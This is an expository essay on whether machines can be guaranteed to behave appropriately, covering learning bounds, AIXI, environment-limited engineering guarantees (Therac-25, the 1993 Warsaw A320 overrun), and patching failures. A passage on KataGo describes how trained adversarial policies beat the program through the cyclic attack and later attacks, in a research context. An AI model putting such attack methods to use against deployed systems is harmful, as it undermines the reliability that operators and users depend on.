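*Machine Self-Reference*, a page on the theory of self-describing programs, explains why a robot watching itself can have complete low-level knowledge of itself without containing an infinite series of models, each inside the last. The robot might see its own workings in a mirror, or build a description of itself by a mechanism like the one that single-celled organisms use to reproduce. But even a machine that knows all its own rules may be unable to work out what they will lead to.

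### Being unable to learn and failing to learn

Some systems keep making a mistake because they have no means of learning from it, while others have the means but don't learn. Von Bülow explains the difference by distinguishing two senses of "capable".

A creature is practically capable of doing something in a type of situation if it would do it in at least some situations of that type. It is technically capable if it would do so were it to represent its situation differently, in a way it can represent things under some circumstances. Von Bülow's example is Otto, who loves Anna but is too frightened to phone and tell her. He knows how to dial and speak, and he would find the call easy if he believed she loved him. So he is technically capable of making it, though he fails every time he tries.

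Von Bülow describes the wasp in a similar way. After an inspection, she enters a state that makes her pull the cricket in. She is technically capable of pulling it straight in after fetching it, because she would do so if she were already in that state. But he thinks she has no learning process by which repeated failure could put her in that state, so he calls her sphexishness "boring". People are sphexish in an "interesting" way when they are technically capable of learning from a mistake and still don't.

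He relied on Wooldridge's version of the story, and the ten wasps that broke the routine in Brockmann's trial don't fit it. His notion of technical capability is also very broad. He says it would be technically easy for him to cut off his own finger, because he could do it if he mistook the finger for a twig and felt no pain. A guarantee is about how the system will actually behave, so it has to concern practical rather than technical capability.

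His account of why people fail to learn is more useful here. A person's beliefs affect what evidence they encounter. Someone with a phobia avoids the situations that would show them there is nothing to fear. Beliefs also affect how a person interprets evidence. If Otto is convinced that people dislike him for some flaw, he will take every unexplained slight as confirmation. So a system can have a good learning mechanism and still keep a false belief indefinitely.

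### A limit on the number of mistakes

For prediction, we can bound the number of mistakes a learning system makes. Suppose a designer lists 1,024 rules for generating a sequence of bits and knows that one of them is correct. At each step, the predictor guesses the bit that most of the remaining rules predict, then discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the predictor makes at most ten mistakes. This predictor is finite and easy to program.

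Solomonoff induction, the ideal method from the last section, gives every program a vote. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave a program of *l* bits a weight of 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. With a suitable way of coding programs, the weights add up to at most 1.

If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, that program starts with weight 2^−100 and keeps it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. After 100 mistakes, at most 2^−100 would be left, all of it belonging to the correct program. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

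Solomonoff also proved a bound for environments that involve chance, such as a biased coin. At each step *t*, let *p*ₜ be the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, and let *q*ₜ be the true probability. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, then

E[ Σ (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

The left-hand side is the total squared error over all time, averaged over the sequences that the environment might produce. For *K* = 100, the right-hand side is about 35. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the predictor makes fewer than 139 errors of 0.5 or more, and fewer than 3,500 errors of 0.1 or more.

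This result is strong because a single method covers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, and the limit on its total error depends only on how complex the environment is.

However, no program can carry out Solomonoff's method, and we can't tell from the bound when the mistakes will occur. A short program can generate a billion 0s followed by nothing but 1s. The predictor will predict almost all the 0s correctly and then be badly wrong about the first 1.

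### From predicting to acting

Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to a system that acts. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its own past actions. Each of these programs is a possible environment. AIXI gives a policy π the value

*V*(π) = Σ 2^−*l*(*q*) × *R*(π, *q*)

where the sum covers all the remaining programs *q*, *l*(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, and *R*(π, *q*) is the total reward that π would collect in *q* up to some fixed future time. AIXI finds the policy with the highest value, performs its first action, observes the result and calculates again.

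No program can carry out AIXI either. Hutter described a computable version that considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and run for at most *t* steps before each action. It needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps to choose one action, so nobody could run it even if *l* were only a few hundred.

AIXI's performance also depends on its prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has any evidence, and more computing power would not change that. For a predictor, a poor choice of programming language adds a constant to *K* and so allows a limited number of extra mistakes. A predictor receives the correct answer after every guess, whatever its prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

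Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any policy that a program can carry out, for as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than some tiny amount. The prior for a given policy puts most of its weight on environments in which AIXI never receives reward again after departing from that policy.

For example, suppose a robot receives a small reward for standing still and would receive ten times as much a metre to its left. If it starts with a strong prior belief that moving would end all reward forever, it will never move and so never discover its mistake. It is in the same position as von Bülow's person with a phobia, although it reasons perfectly from its beliefs. We could force the robot to explore, but in an environment with traps, exploring might destroy it.

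### The model inside a general agent

AIXI's knowledge of possible environments is an ideal, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a practical agent can't achieve a wide range of long-term goals without having learned, at least implicitly, how its environment works. This applies even to an agent that just senses and responds. Brooks argued that such an agent could act intelligently because the world is its own best model.

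The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

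They assume that the agent is competent but not perfect. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, we can then estimate the probability *P* of each transition, and our estimate will be out by no more than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. One requires the door to open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, and the other requires it to open more than 20 times. The robot has to commit to one of them with its first action, and a competent robot chooses the more likely one. By varying the number 20 and finding the point at which the robot changes its choice, we can estimate how often the door opens.

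If *P* is a half, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, our estimate is off by at most about 0.105. If the agent can handle goals with 5,001 subgoals, the maximum error falls to about 0.01. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained. It also doesn't assume that the agent consults a separate model when it acts, so the information may exist only in the pattern of its choices.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to any of them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

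In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a similar claim, that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. The model in their own theorem must contain much more, enough information to simulate the environment and so, in principle, to plan for goals the agent has never had. A list of responses to familiar goals need not contain that information. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions needs no such model.

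This is good evidence that general competence requires more than a collection of separate responses. But it shows what a competent agent must have learned, and doesn't guarantee that any learning method will produce such an agent. It also addresses competence at many goals in one environment, whereas Dennett's claim is about many environments.

Even in its own environment, the agent may not know about rare events. If *P* is 0.01, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.02, so the agent could behave as if something that happens once in a hundred times never happened. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A change in the environment can make other properties relevant.

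Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever an engine overheats. A robot can predict either event from the other without knowing which causes which. If somebody disconnects the light, a robot that assumes the engine is cool whenever the light is off will let an overheating engine burn out.

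The theorem's assumptions also exclude the two-door example, because the robot in the corridor couldn't see where the shaft was and couldn't climb out after falling in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments the agent can only partly see. But even with a perfect model of the odds, the robot wouldn't know which door to open.

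### What a learner can promise

A learning rule is a finite mechanism too. The rule usually stays the same while the behaviour it produces changes, and if a higher rule changes it, the higher rule is also part of the mechanism. So learning doesn't take a system outside the class Dennett was discussing. For any predictor that a program can carry out, including one that learns, the diagonal construction gives a sequence on which every prediction is wrong.

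A defender of learning can accept all this and claim only that, within some class of environments, the system will eventually behave appropriately, even if it makes mistakes first. The original wasp's failures would not refute this claim. A naturalist who always moves the cricket is a very simple environment, and a learner with a suitable tester should soon learn to deal with him. To keep making the learner fail, he would have to change his trick each time it adjusted.

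This also weakens Dennett's claim that testing a system under further conditions will always reveal a rigid routine. A system that makes a mistake once and then corrects it had a gap in its knowledge, but it is not rigid like the wasp, which was still repeating her routine at the fortieth inspection. A learner that never improves on its diagonal sequence is rigid in that way, and so is a robot whose prior stops it from moving.

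The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in a book review that natural selection does not require perfect recognisers of meaning, even if they are possible. However, a species can survive the loss of many individuals, while the owner of a single machine may not be able to tolerate one failure.

A promise of eventual success is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that every act will be appropriate. If the promise has no deadline, no finite trial can refute it, because a system that has failed a thousand times might succeed from then on. The voting predictor has a definite limit of ten mistakes only because its designer listed 1,024 rules and the correct one was among them.

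## Guarantees limited to a stated set of environments

Many of the promises that engineers make about aircraft, medical machines and software depend on a stated condition, as the voting predictor's limit on mistakes does. Engineers can prove some of these promises. Each promise covers only environments that meet its condition, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems about unrestricted environments. Dennett allowed that a designer could guarantee responses to a limited number of inputs, but infinitely many environments may meet an engineer's condition.

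### The form of the promise

In an engineer's guarantee, a specification *S*, which is a written statement of what must or must not happen, takes the place of "behaves appropriately". For a machine *M* and an environment class *E*, the guarantee is this claim:

For every environment *e* in *E*, *M* running in *e* satisfies *S*.

Computer scientists write the last part as *M* ‖ *e* ⊨ *S*, where ‖ combines the machine with its environment and ⊨ means "satisfies". The claim does not cover environments outside *E*, where the machine may do well or badly.

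The specification can omit something the designer wants. For example, a tank with a hole in the bottom satisfies "the tank never overflows" but is useless for storing liquid.

### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a tank can hold 1,000 litres and starts empty. Water flows in at a varying rate that never exceeds 20 litres a second. A controller reads the level once a second. If the level is 900 litres or more, the controller opens a drain that removes 30 litres a second until the next reading. Otherwise it keeps the drain shut.

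We can prove that the level never passes 920 litres. Suppose it is no higher than that at some reading. There are two cases:

- If the level is below 900, the drain is shut. At most 20 litres enter before the next reading, so the level stays below 920.
- If the level is between 900 and 920, the drain is open and removes water faster than it can enter, so the level falls.

Either way, the level is at most 920 at the next reading, and the same reasoning applies to each later second. Since the tank starts empty, it always has room for at least 80 more litres. The drain never takes the level below 870, because it opens only at 900 or more and removes at most 30 litres before the next reading.

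This guarantee covers infinitely many environments. The inflow may be steady, come in bursts, or be chosen from moment to moment by someone who has read the controller's program and wants to flood the floor. The proof needs only two cases because it relies only on the limit of 20 litres a second, which all these environments share.

Suppose somebody connects a second pump and the inflow rises to 40 litres a second. The drain opens at 900 litres, but the level keeps rising by 10 litres a second, and the tank is full ten seconds later. The controller has followed its rule and the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because this environment is not in *E*.

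The proof also relied on unstated assumptions. If the sensor reads 120 litres low, the tank can overflow even at the permitted inflow, because the drain won't open until the true level is 1,020 litres. A blocked drain could also cause an overflow. A full statement of *E* and *M* would have to rule out both faults.

### Robustness as a set of deviations

The controller can handle some inflows above the guaranteed limit, and no single number describes all of them. The same proof shows that an inflow of up to 30 litres a second never takes the level past 930. A single one-second burst at 100 litres a second is also safe if the inflow stays within the original limit before and after it.

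*A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines a machine's robustness as the largest set of deviations from its expected environment under which the machine still guarantees a given property. If *W* contains every sequence of environmental actions for which the machine guarantees the property, and *N* contains the expected sequences, then the robustness is *W* − *N*, the sequences in *W* that are not in *N*.

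The worked example resembles the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. The machine can deliver an electron beam or X-rays. The X-ray mode uses roughly a hundred times as much current, so a device called a spreader has to be in place to weaken the beam. The property is that the machine never delivers a beam in X-ray mode while the spreader is out of place.

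The designers expect the operator to select a mode, press Enter to confirm it and press a third key to fire. A program can search every combined state of the machine and an operator who follows these steps, and it finds that the property always holds.

But the operator may select X-rays by mistake, press Up to go back, select the electron beam, confirm and fire. The part of the machine that sets the beam takes time to switch modes. If the operator fires before it has finished, the patient may receive the X-ray beam with the spreader already out of the way. Zhang and colleagues say this was one of the failures that caused the real overdoses. In their redesign, the firing key works only once the switch is complete, so this sequence of keys belongs to the robustness of the new design but not of the old one.

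To calculate *W*, their program marks every state in which the machine has broken the property. It also marks every state from which the machine could break the property by its own internal steps, since no operator could then prevent it. The sequences that never lead to a marked state make up *W*. *W* may contain infinitely many deviations, so the program groups them by the last normal state and the first abnormal action, which gives a finite list that a designer can read.

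The method can also compare two designs, each of which may tolerate deviations that the other does not. It can also compare two properties of the same design. For example, a machine might never give an overdose because of a misplaced spreader, whatever keys the operator presses, but still sometimes give the wrong dose.

The results cover only what the model can represent. This model includes every order in which an operator might press the keys, far more than its designers would think to test. It does not include a jammed spreader motor, because no sequence of key presses corresponds to that fault.

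### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The Polish inquiry, in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), describes three ways the aircraft could slow down on the ground, each with its own conditions:

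- **Ground spoilers**, panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift, required one of two things. Either the shock absorbers on both main landing legs had to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or the wheels on both legs had to be turning at more than 72 knots (133 kilometres an hour).
- **Reverse thrust** from the engines required both shock absorbers to be compressed.
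- **Wheel brakes**, in their normal mode, required the wheels on both legs to be turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

Deploying spoilers or reverse thrust in flight can be disastrous, so it made sense to lock them until the aircraft was on the ground. The crew could not override the lock.

Two aircraft that landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. The crew therefore flew about 20 knots faster than usual, which Lufthansa's manual allowed if the runway was long enough. The tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to the right, but a weather front was crossing the airfield, and by touchdown there was a tailwind of 18 knots, above the operational limit of 10. The aircraft passed 50 feet at 159 knots, compared with the 130 the manual gave for its weight. The pilot banked to the right to counter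 the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right leg registers contact |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel registers contact |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left leg registers contact, and the lock releases |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully raised |
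| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reverse thrust at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway |

The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the lock released, when too little runway remained to stop the aircraft. It hit an embankment 90 metres past the end of the runway and caught fire. The captain in command and one passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

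The aircraft failed to meet the conditions sooner because it was moving so fast that its wings were still carrying most of its weight. Leyman (1996), an engineer with past connections to Airbus, calculated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that only 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels when the nose came down, while compressing both shock absorbers took about 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, the lock would have held for about four seconds. The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheels turning at 72 knots, should have been easy to meet at a ground speed of 170 knots. But the tyres were worn and the runway was covered in water, so the wheels skated and did not spin up.

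The software did what its designers had specified. The engineer Eunsuk Kang writes in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* that the rules a machine follows meet a requirement only in combination with assumptions about the world. Here the rule was to release the lock when the legs or wheels gave the right signals, and the requirement was that the aircraft could brake once it had landed. The mistake was in the assumption connecting them, that an aircraft on the runway would produce those signals almost at once. At Warsaw, the aircraft took nine seconds to produce them.

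Unlike the robot at the two doors, the system had some relevant information. The right shock absorber was compressed at the first contact, and the nose wheel was down three seconds later. Leyman notes that the larger Airbus A330 and A340 accepted one main leg and the nose leg as proof of landing. His table suggests that with this rule alone, the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. His text gives 2,510 metres, but in the table that figure also assumes no skating.

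The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking system as a contributing factor. It found that the crew could still have abandoned the landing and would have been justified in doing so. Leyman declines to single out one cause, since changing any of several conditions might have prevented the accident. The tailwind was well above the published limit, so the accident did not refute any guarantee about landings within the limits, but such a guarantee did not protect the people on board.

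The inquiry recommended that Airbus consider letting crews use the spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency even when the conditions were not met. Regulators later required two other changes, though neither order mentions Warsaw. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320-111, -211, and -231 Airplanes* (1994) required two-stage shock absorbers so that the aircraft would sense the ground sooner. Airbus had described this modification in a bulletin in June 1993, three months before the accident, and one respondent to the FAA's proposal claimed that the modification was only for passenger comfort.

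The French order, the DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), gave operators twelve months to activate a new spoiler function intended to reduce delays in braking after landings in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa had advised crews to use less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus had introduced logic to remove part of the lift immediately at touchdown.

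### Falling back to a safe action

At Warsaw, the cockpit instruments showed the tailwind during the approach, a sign that the landing was outside its limits. The crew could have safely climbed away, but they did not connect the sign with that response. Engineers can build a machine to make this connection.

Kang proposes a monitor that watches the environment while the system runs. If the monitor detects a deviation that the designers listed, it triggers the response they prepared, such as switching to standby computers when part of a network fails. If it detects one they did not list, it triggers a more drastic action, such as an orderly shutdown. The designers then don't have to foresee every way their assumptions might fail, as long as the monitor can detect that something has gone wrong.

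We can add such a monitor to the tank. A float switch at 950 litres closes the inlet, which takes up to one second. In the original environment class the level never passes 920 litres, so the switch never trips. If it does trip, some assumption must have failed, but the designer need not know whether the cause was a second pump, a blocked drain or a faulty sensor. The tank has room for 50 more litres when the switch trips, so it can't overflow at any inflow up to 50 litres a second, even if the drain is completely blocked.

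With the fallback, the tank receives no water while the inlet is closed, and the switch would also cut off the one-second burst that the tank could have absorbed. In exchange, the designer gets a second guarantee that covers a wider class of environments but has a weaker specification. This guarantee has its own assumptions, such as that the float doesn't stick.

Fallback works only if the machine can detect the departure from *E* in time to act. If water enters at 200 litres a second, the tank may overflow before the inlet has closed, and the robot in the flooding corridor has no warning.

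A safe action also has to exist. If the tank is outdoors and fills with rain, there is no inlet to close. For the robot, standing still is fatal too. A safe action may be available only for a while. The crew at Warsaw could have abandoned the landing earlier, but near the end of the runway the pilot could only try to steer away from the embankment.

The obvious default for the braking lock differed between the air and the ground. Keeping the spoilers down is safe in flight but dangerous on a short, wet runway, and the reverse is true of raising them fully. A partial response can help, because the system doesn't need to tell the two environments apart if the same action is acceptable in both. According to Leyman, the later logic removed some of the lift at touchdown but left enough for the aircraft to abandon the landing.

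### Who checks the environment class

One objection is that this moves the problem into the choice of *E*. The proof shows that the tank won't overflow if the inflow stays within the limit, but the owner wants to know whether it will overflow in the actual building. That depends on what the building's pumps will do, which no proof about the controller can establish.

A guarantee of this form is also too easy to obtain. For any machine and specification, we can let *E* contain exactly the environments in which the machine satisfies the specification. The guarantee is then true by definition, even for a controller that never opens the drain. Zhang and colleagues calculate a set much like this. The set alone does not show that the machine is good, but it is useful to a designer who compares it with the environments the machine is likely to meet.

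Defenders can reply that *E* is at least written down. An owner can put a meter on the pipe and compare its readings with 20 litres a second, but nobody could measure whether a tank will "behave appropriately". Kang recommends searching for failures before building anything, by applying guide words to each assumption. For the assumption that a network delivers messages in 50 milliseconds on average, designers would use MORE to consider a slower network and NOT to consider one that fails to deliver messages. Kang accepts that "no practical system will be robust against all possible deviations", so designers have to decide which ones matter.

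The Warsaw accident supports both sides. The limit on tailwind was written down, and the crew had the instruments to check it. The assumption that a landed aircraft would quickly compress both legs was harder to notice, because nobody had to state it to write the braking rule. But comparing three figures would have revealed its consequences before anyone flew the approach. Leyman calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed an extra 15 knots, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left a margin of only three in gusty weather.

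This kind of check covers only assumptions that someone has written down, and later A320 incidents involved different assumptions. EASA's *Airbus A318/A319/A320/A321 Standard Operating Procedures* (2008), a European safety notice, attributes several overruns partly to spoilers that stayed down because one throttle lever was above idle. FlightGlobal reported another accident in which a shallow bounce on landing left one channel of a flight computer treating the aircraft as airborne while the other treated it as on the ground. The crew lost control of both elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down.

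The reply is therefore stronger when *E* consists of a few measurable quantities than when it depends on a long list of things that nobody expects to go wrong. If *E* is written down, the owner can see what to measure and when the guarantee no longer applies, though *E* may still be false.

Sometimes engineers can also make *E* true. The owner of the tank could fit a pipe too narrow to carry more than 20 litres a second at the available pressure, and an airport could close a runway whenever the tailwind exceeds 10 knots. The guarantee then depends on the pipe or the closure rule, which is easier to inspect than the intentions of whoever controls the pumps. This approach suits machines with a fixed job in a place their owners control, but it is much less useful for machines meant to work in settings their designers did not list, such as general-purpose AI systems.

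## Whether repairing failures one at a time closes the gap

When designers can't list the settings a machine will meet, they usually put it to work and repair each failure as it turns up. Dennett held that this never ends, because some further condition will always defeat the machine. People who rely on software updates assume that each repair leaves less to go wrong, and that the machine will eventually be good enough. Both views can be correct, because repairs may leave less to go wrong without ever removing every condition that would defeat the machine.

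### Three measures of progress

We can measure the progress of repairs in at least three ways:

- how many failing conditions remain
- how likely the machine is to meet one of them in ordinary use
- how much effort someone needs to find one on purpose

Suppose infinitely many kinds of condition make a delivery robot fail. The most common occurs on 0.5% of trips, the next on 0.25%, and each later kind half as often as the one before, so the robot fails on 1% of trips in total. If the designers repair the ten most common kinds, infinitely many remain, but the robot fails on only about one trip in 100,000 instead of one in 100.

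Progress is slower if rare failures make up more of the total. Suppose the robot again fails on 1% of trips, but the second kind of failure is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on. Repairing the ten most common kinds now leaves a failure on about one trip in 1,700, and repairing a hundred leaves one in about 16,500. The hundredth kind occurs once in 1.6 million trips, so the designers may not discover it for years.

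Both examples assume that repairs cause no new failures, but giving the wasp a permanent memory let in a fly. If each repair introduces *r* new failures on average, a machine that starts with 12 failures will need about 12/(1 − *r*) repairs, or 24 if *r* is one half. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number of repairs is infinite, even if every repair fixes the failure it was meant for.

How hard a failure is to find on purpose may have little to do with how often it happens by chance. Suppose the robot freezes whenever a certain ten-digit number appears on a parcel. If the numbers are random, this happens once in ten billion parcels. But if the robot also hesitates a little longer for each correct digit, counting from the left, someone who prints their own labels and times it can work out the number one digit at a time, in at most 100 tries. The patched predictor was even easier to defeat,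 since reversing its guesses always gave a new failure.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Designers can estimate how often a system will fail in ways they have never seen. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose that in 10,000 trials, 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once. Any of these trials, had it come last, would have shown a new kind of failure only if that kind occurred in no other trial, which is true of 12 trials. If the next trial is like the others, the estimated chance that it shows a new kind is therefore 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

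More exactly, let *pᵢ* be the chance that a trial shows failure *i*. After *n* trials, the expected total chance of the kinds still unseen is

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. The two sums are almost equal for rare failures.

We can't tell from the estimate how many kinds of failure remain. The 0.12% might consist of 24 kinds that each arise once in 20,000 trials, or of 1.2 million kinds that each arise once in a billion. A designer could hope to repair all 24, but if there were 1.2 million, hardly any single repair would make a noticeable difference.

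Repairing the 12 known failures doesn't reduce the 0.12% either, because that figure is the chance of meeting a different kind of failure. It falls only if more trials reveal more kinds of failure, or if a repair happens to cover conditions that nobody has met yet.

If no failure has occurred, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller still. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 3/*n*. For 10,000 such trials, the limit is 0.03%.

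The rule requires a great deal of testing for rare failures. To show that a car causes some kind of accident less than once in 100 million miles, its makers need to test it for about 300 million miles without one. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has one of the largest records of driverless travel. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, 300 million miles would take almost three years.

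Both methods assume that past and future trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions. A record of landings on dry runways would not have covered the wet runway at Warsaw. A new city, a hard winter, or a person deliberately looking for failures can change the mix.

They also assume that the machine stays the same, but a repair changes it. Strictly, the count of clean trials should restart at zero after every update. Designers can argue that older trials still count if the update changed nothing relevant, but the argument fails if they misjudge what is relevant.

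### A Go program and its trained opponents

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It plays better than any human. A neural network, trained mostly on games the program plays against itself, suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and the number of visits before each move roughly measures how much computation the program uses.

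Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known method, the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and does not detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

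KataGo fails here because it relies on a compressed evaluation of positions, and its opponents found positions where that evaluation is wrong. It doesn't fail merely because it is finite, since a large enough lookup table could play Go perfectly. The failure also differs from the robot's at the two doors, because KataGo has access to the whole board and the rules.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-written positions based on the attack. Online players then found other arrangements that worked, so he added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues still found the central weakness in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

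*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the same repair after more than twice as much of this training. The researchers trained new opponents against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024, and these opponents beat both. One opponent won 91% of its games against the 2023 network when KataGo used 512 visits a move. It got KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly, without using a ring. This attack weakened faster than the cyclic attack as KataGo searched further ahead, but a human expert could also reproduce the new attacks.

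The study tried two other defences. One was to repeatedly train a new attacker and then train KataGo against it, and the other was to replace the network with one of a different design. New attackers beat both defences too.

We can't read the fall from 97% to 91% as a small improvement, because the networks, opponents and settings all differed. It is more telling that the 2023 network lost to a new kind of attack. Training against rings had not taught it to avoid other blunders, and a searcher could still find one.

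Wu had to write the ring positions by hand, which suggests that they rarely came up when KataGo played itself. These results don't show that KataGo often fails in ordinary games. But once the search had revealed the trick, people began to use it online, so a Good–Turing estimate based on earlier games would have been too low for later ones.

The 2024 study does not show how later networks would perform, and win rates alone don't show whether winning opponents are becoming harder to find. If each repair multiplied the computing time needed to train a winning opponent by ten, a few more repairs might make the attack impractical for almost everyone, but if the computing time stayed the same, the repairs would not stop anyone willing to use that much.

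### The fault in the school bus software

Waymo's repairs to its robotaxis show how patching works when failures turn up by chance, since traffic isn't trained to defeat the cars. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. An update released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to clear the road while children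 were still getting on or off.

Neither part caused this trouble alone. The old feature had done no such harm before the update, and better predictions of other drivers' intentions sound like an improvement. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July, but those miles provided no evidence about the combination, which did not yet exist.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to five miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The repair stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. The update also changed other aspects of how the cars behave near school buses. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

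Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished the repair. When a company owns its cars and updates them remotely, a recall can be mainly a record of a change it has already made. Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles, filed in May 2025, concerned software older than a November 2024 release (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

### What happened after the repair

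Austin's school district has cameras on all its buses and cites the owner of any vehicle that passes one illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district, in a memo of 20 November, counted five more violations since 5 November, when Waymo wrote to it about the new software. They are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars did not receive the new software until 17 November.

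The later cases are harder to dismiss. By 1 December the district had issued Waymo its twentieth citation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives dates for four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. By then the whole fleet had the new software. In early December the district had lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed.

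The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January case. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction correctly stopped for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

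On this account, the car did not repeat the recalled fault. The repair required the cars to stay still for a school bus with active signals, but a car can follow that rule only if its software identifies such a bus. Here the software could not identify one with confidence, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The wasp's patches had the same weakness, since each relied on some sign that its condition held. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

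There may have been several faults from the start. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it repaired, but a letter from Austin's school district that NHTSA cited in November 2025 listed 19 incidents in that city alone. The recall describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on, while the transport director said some had not stopped at all. If there were several faults, the repair may have fixed one without ending the violations.

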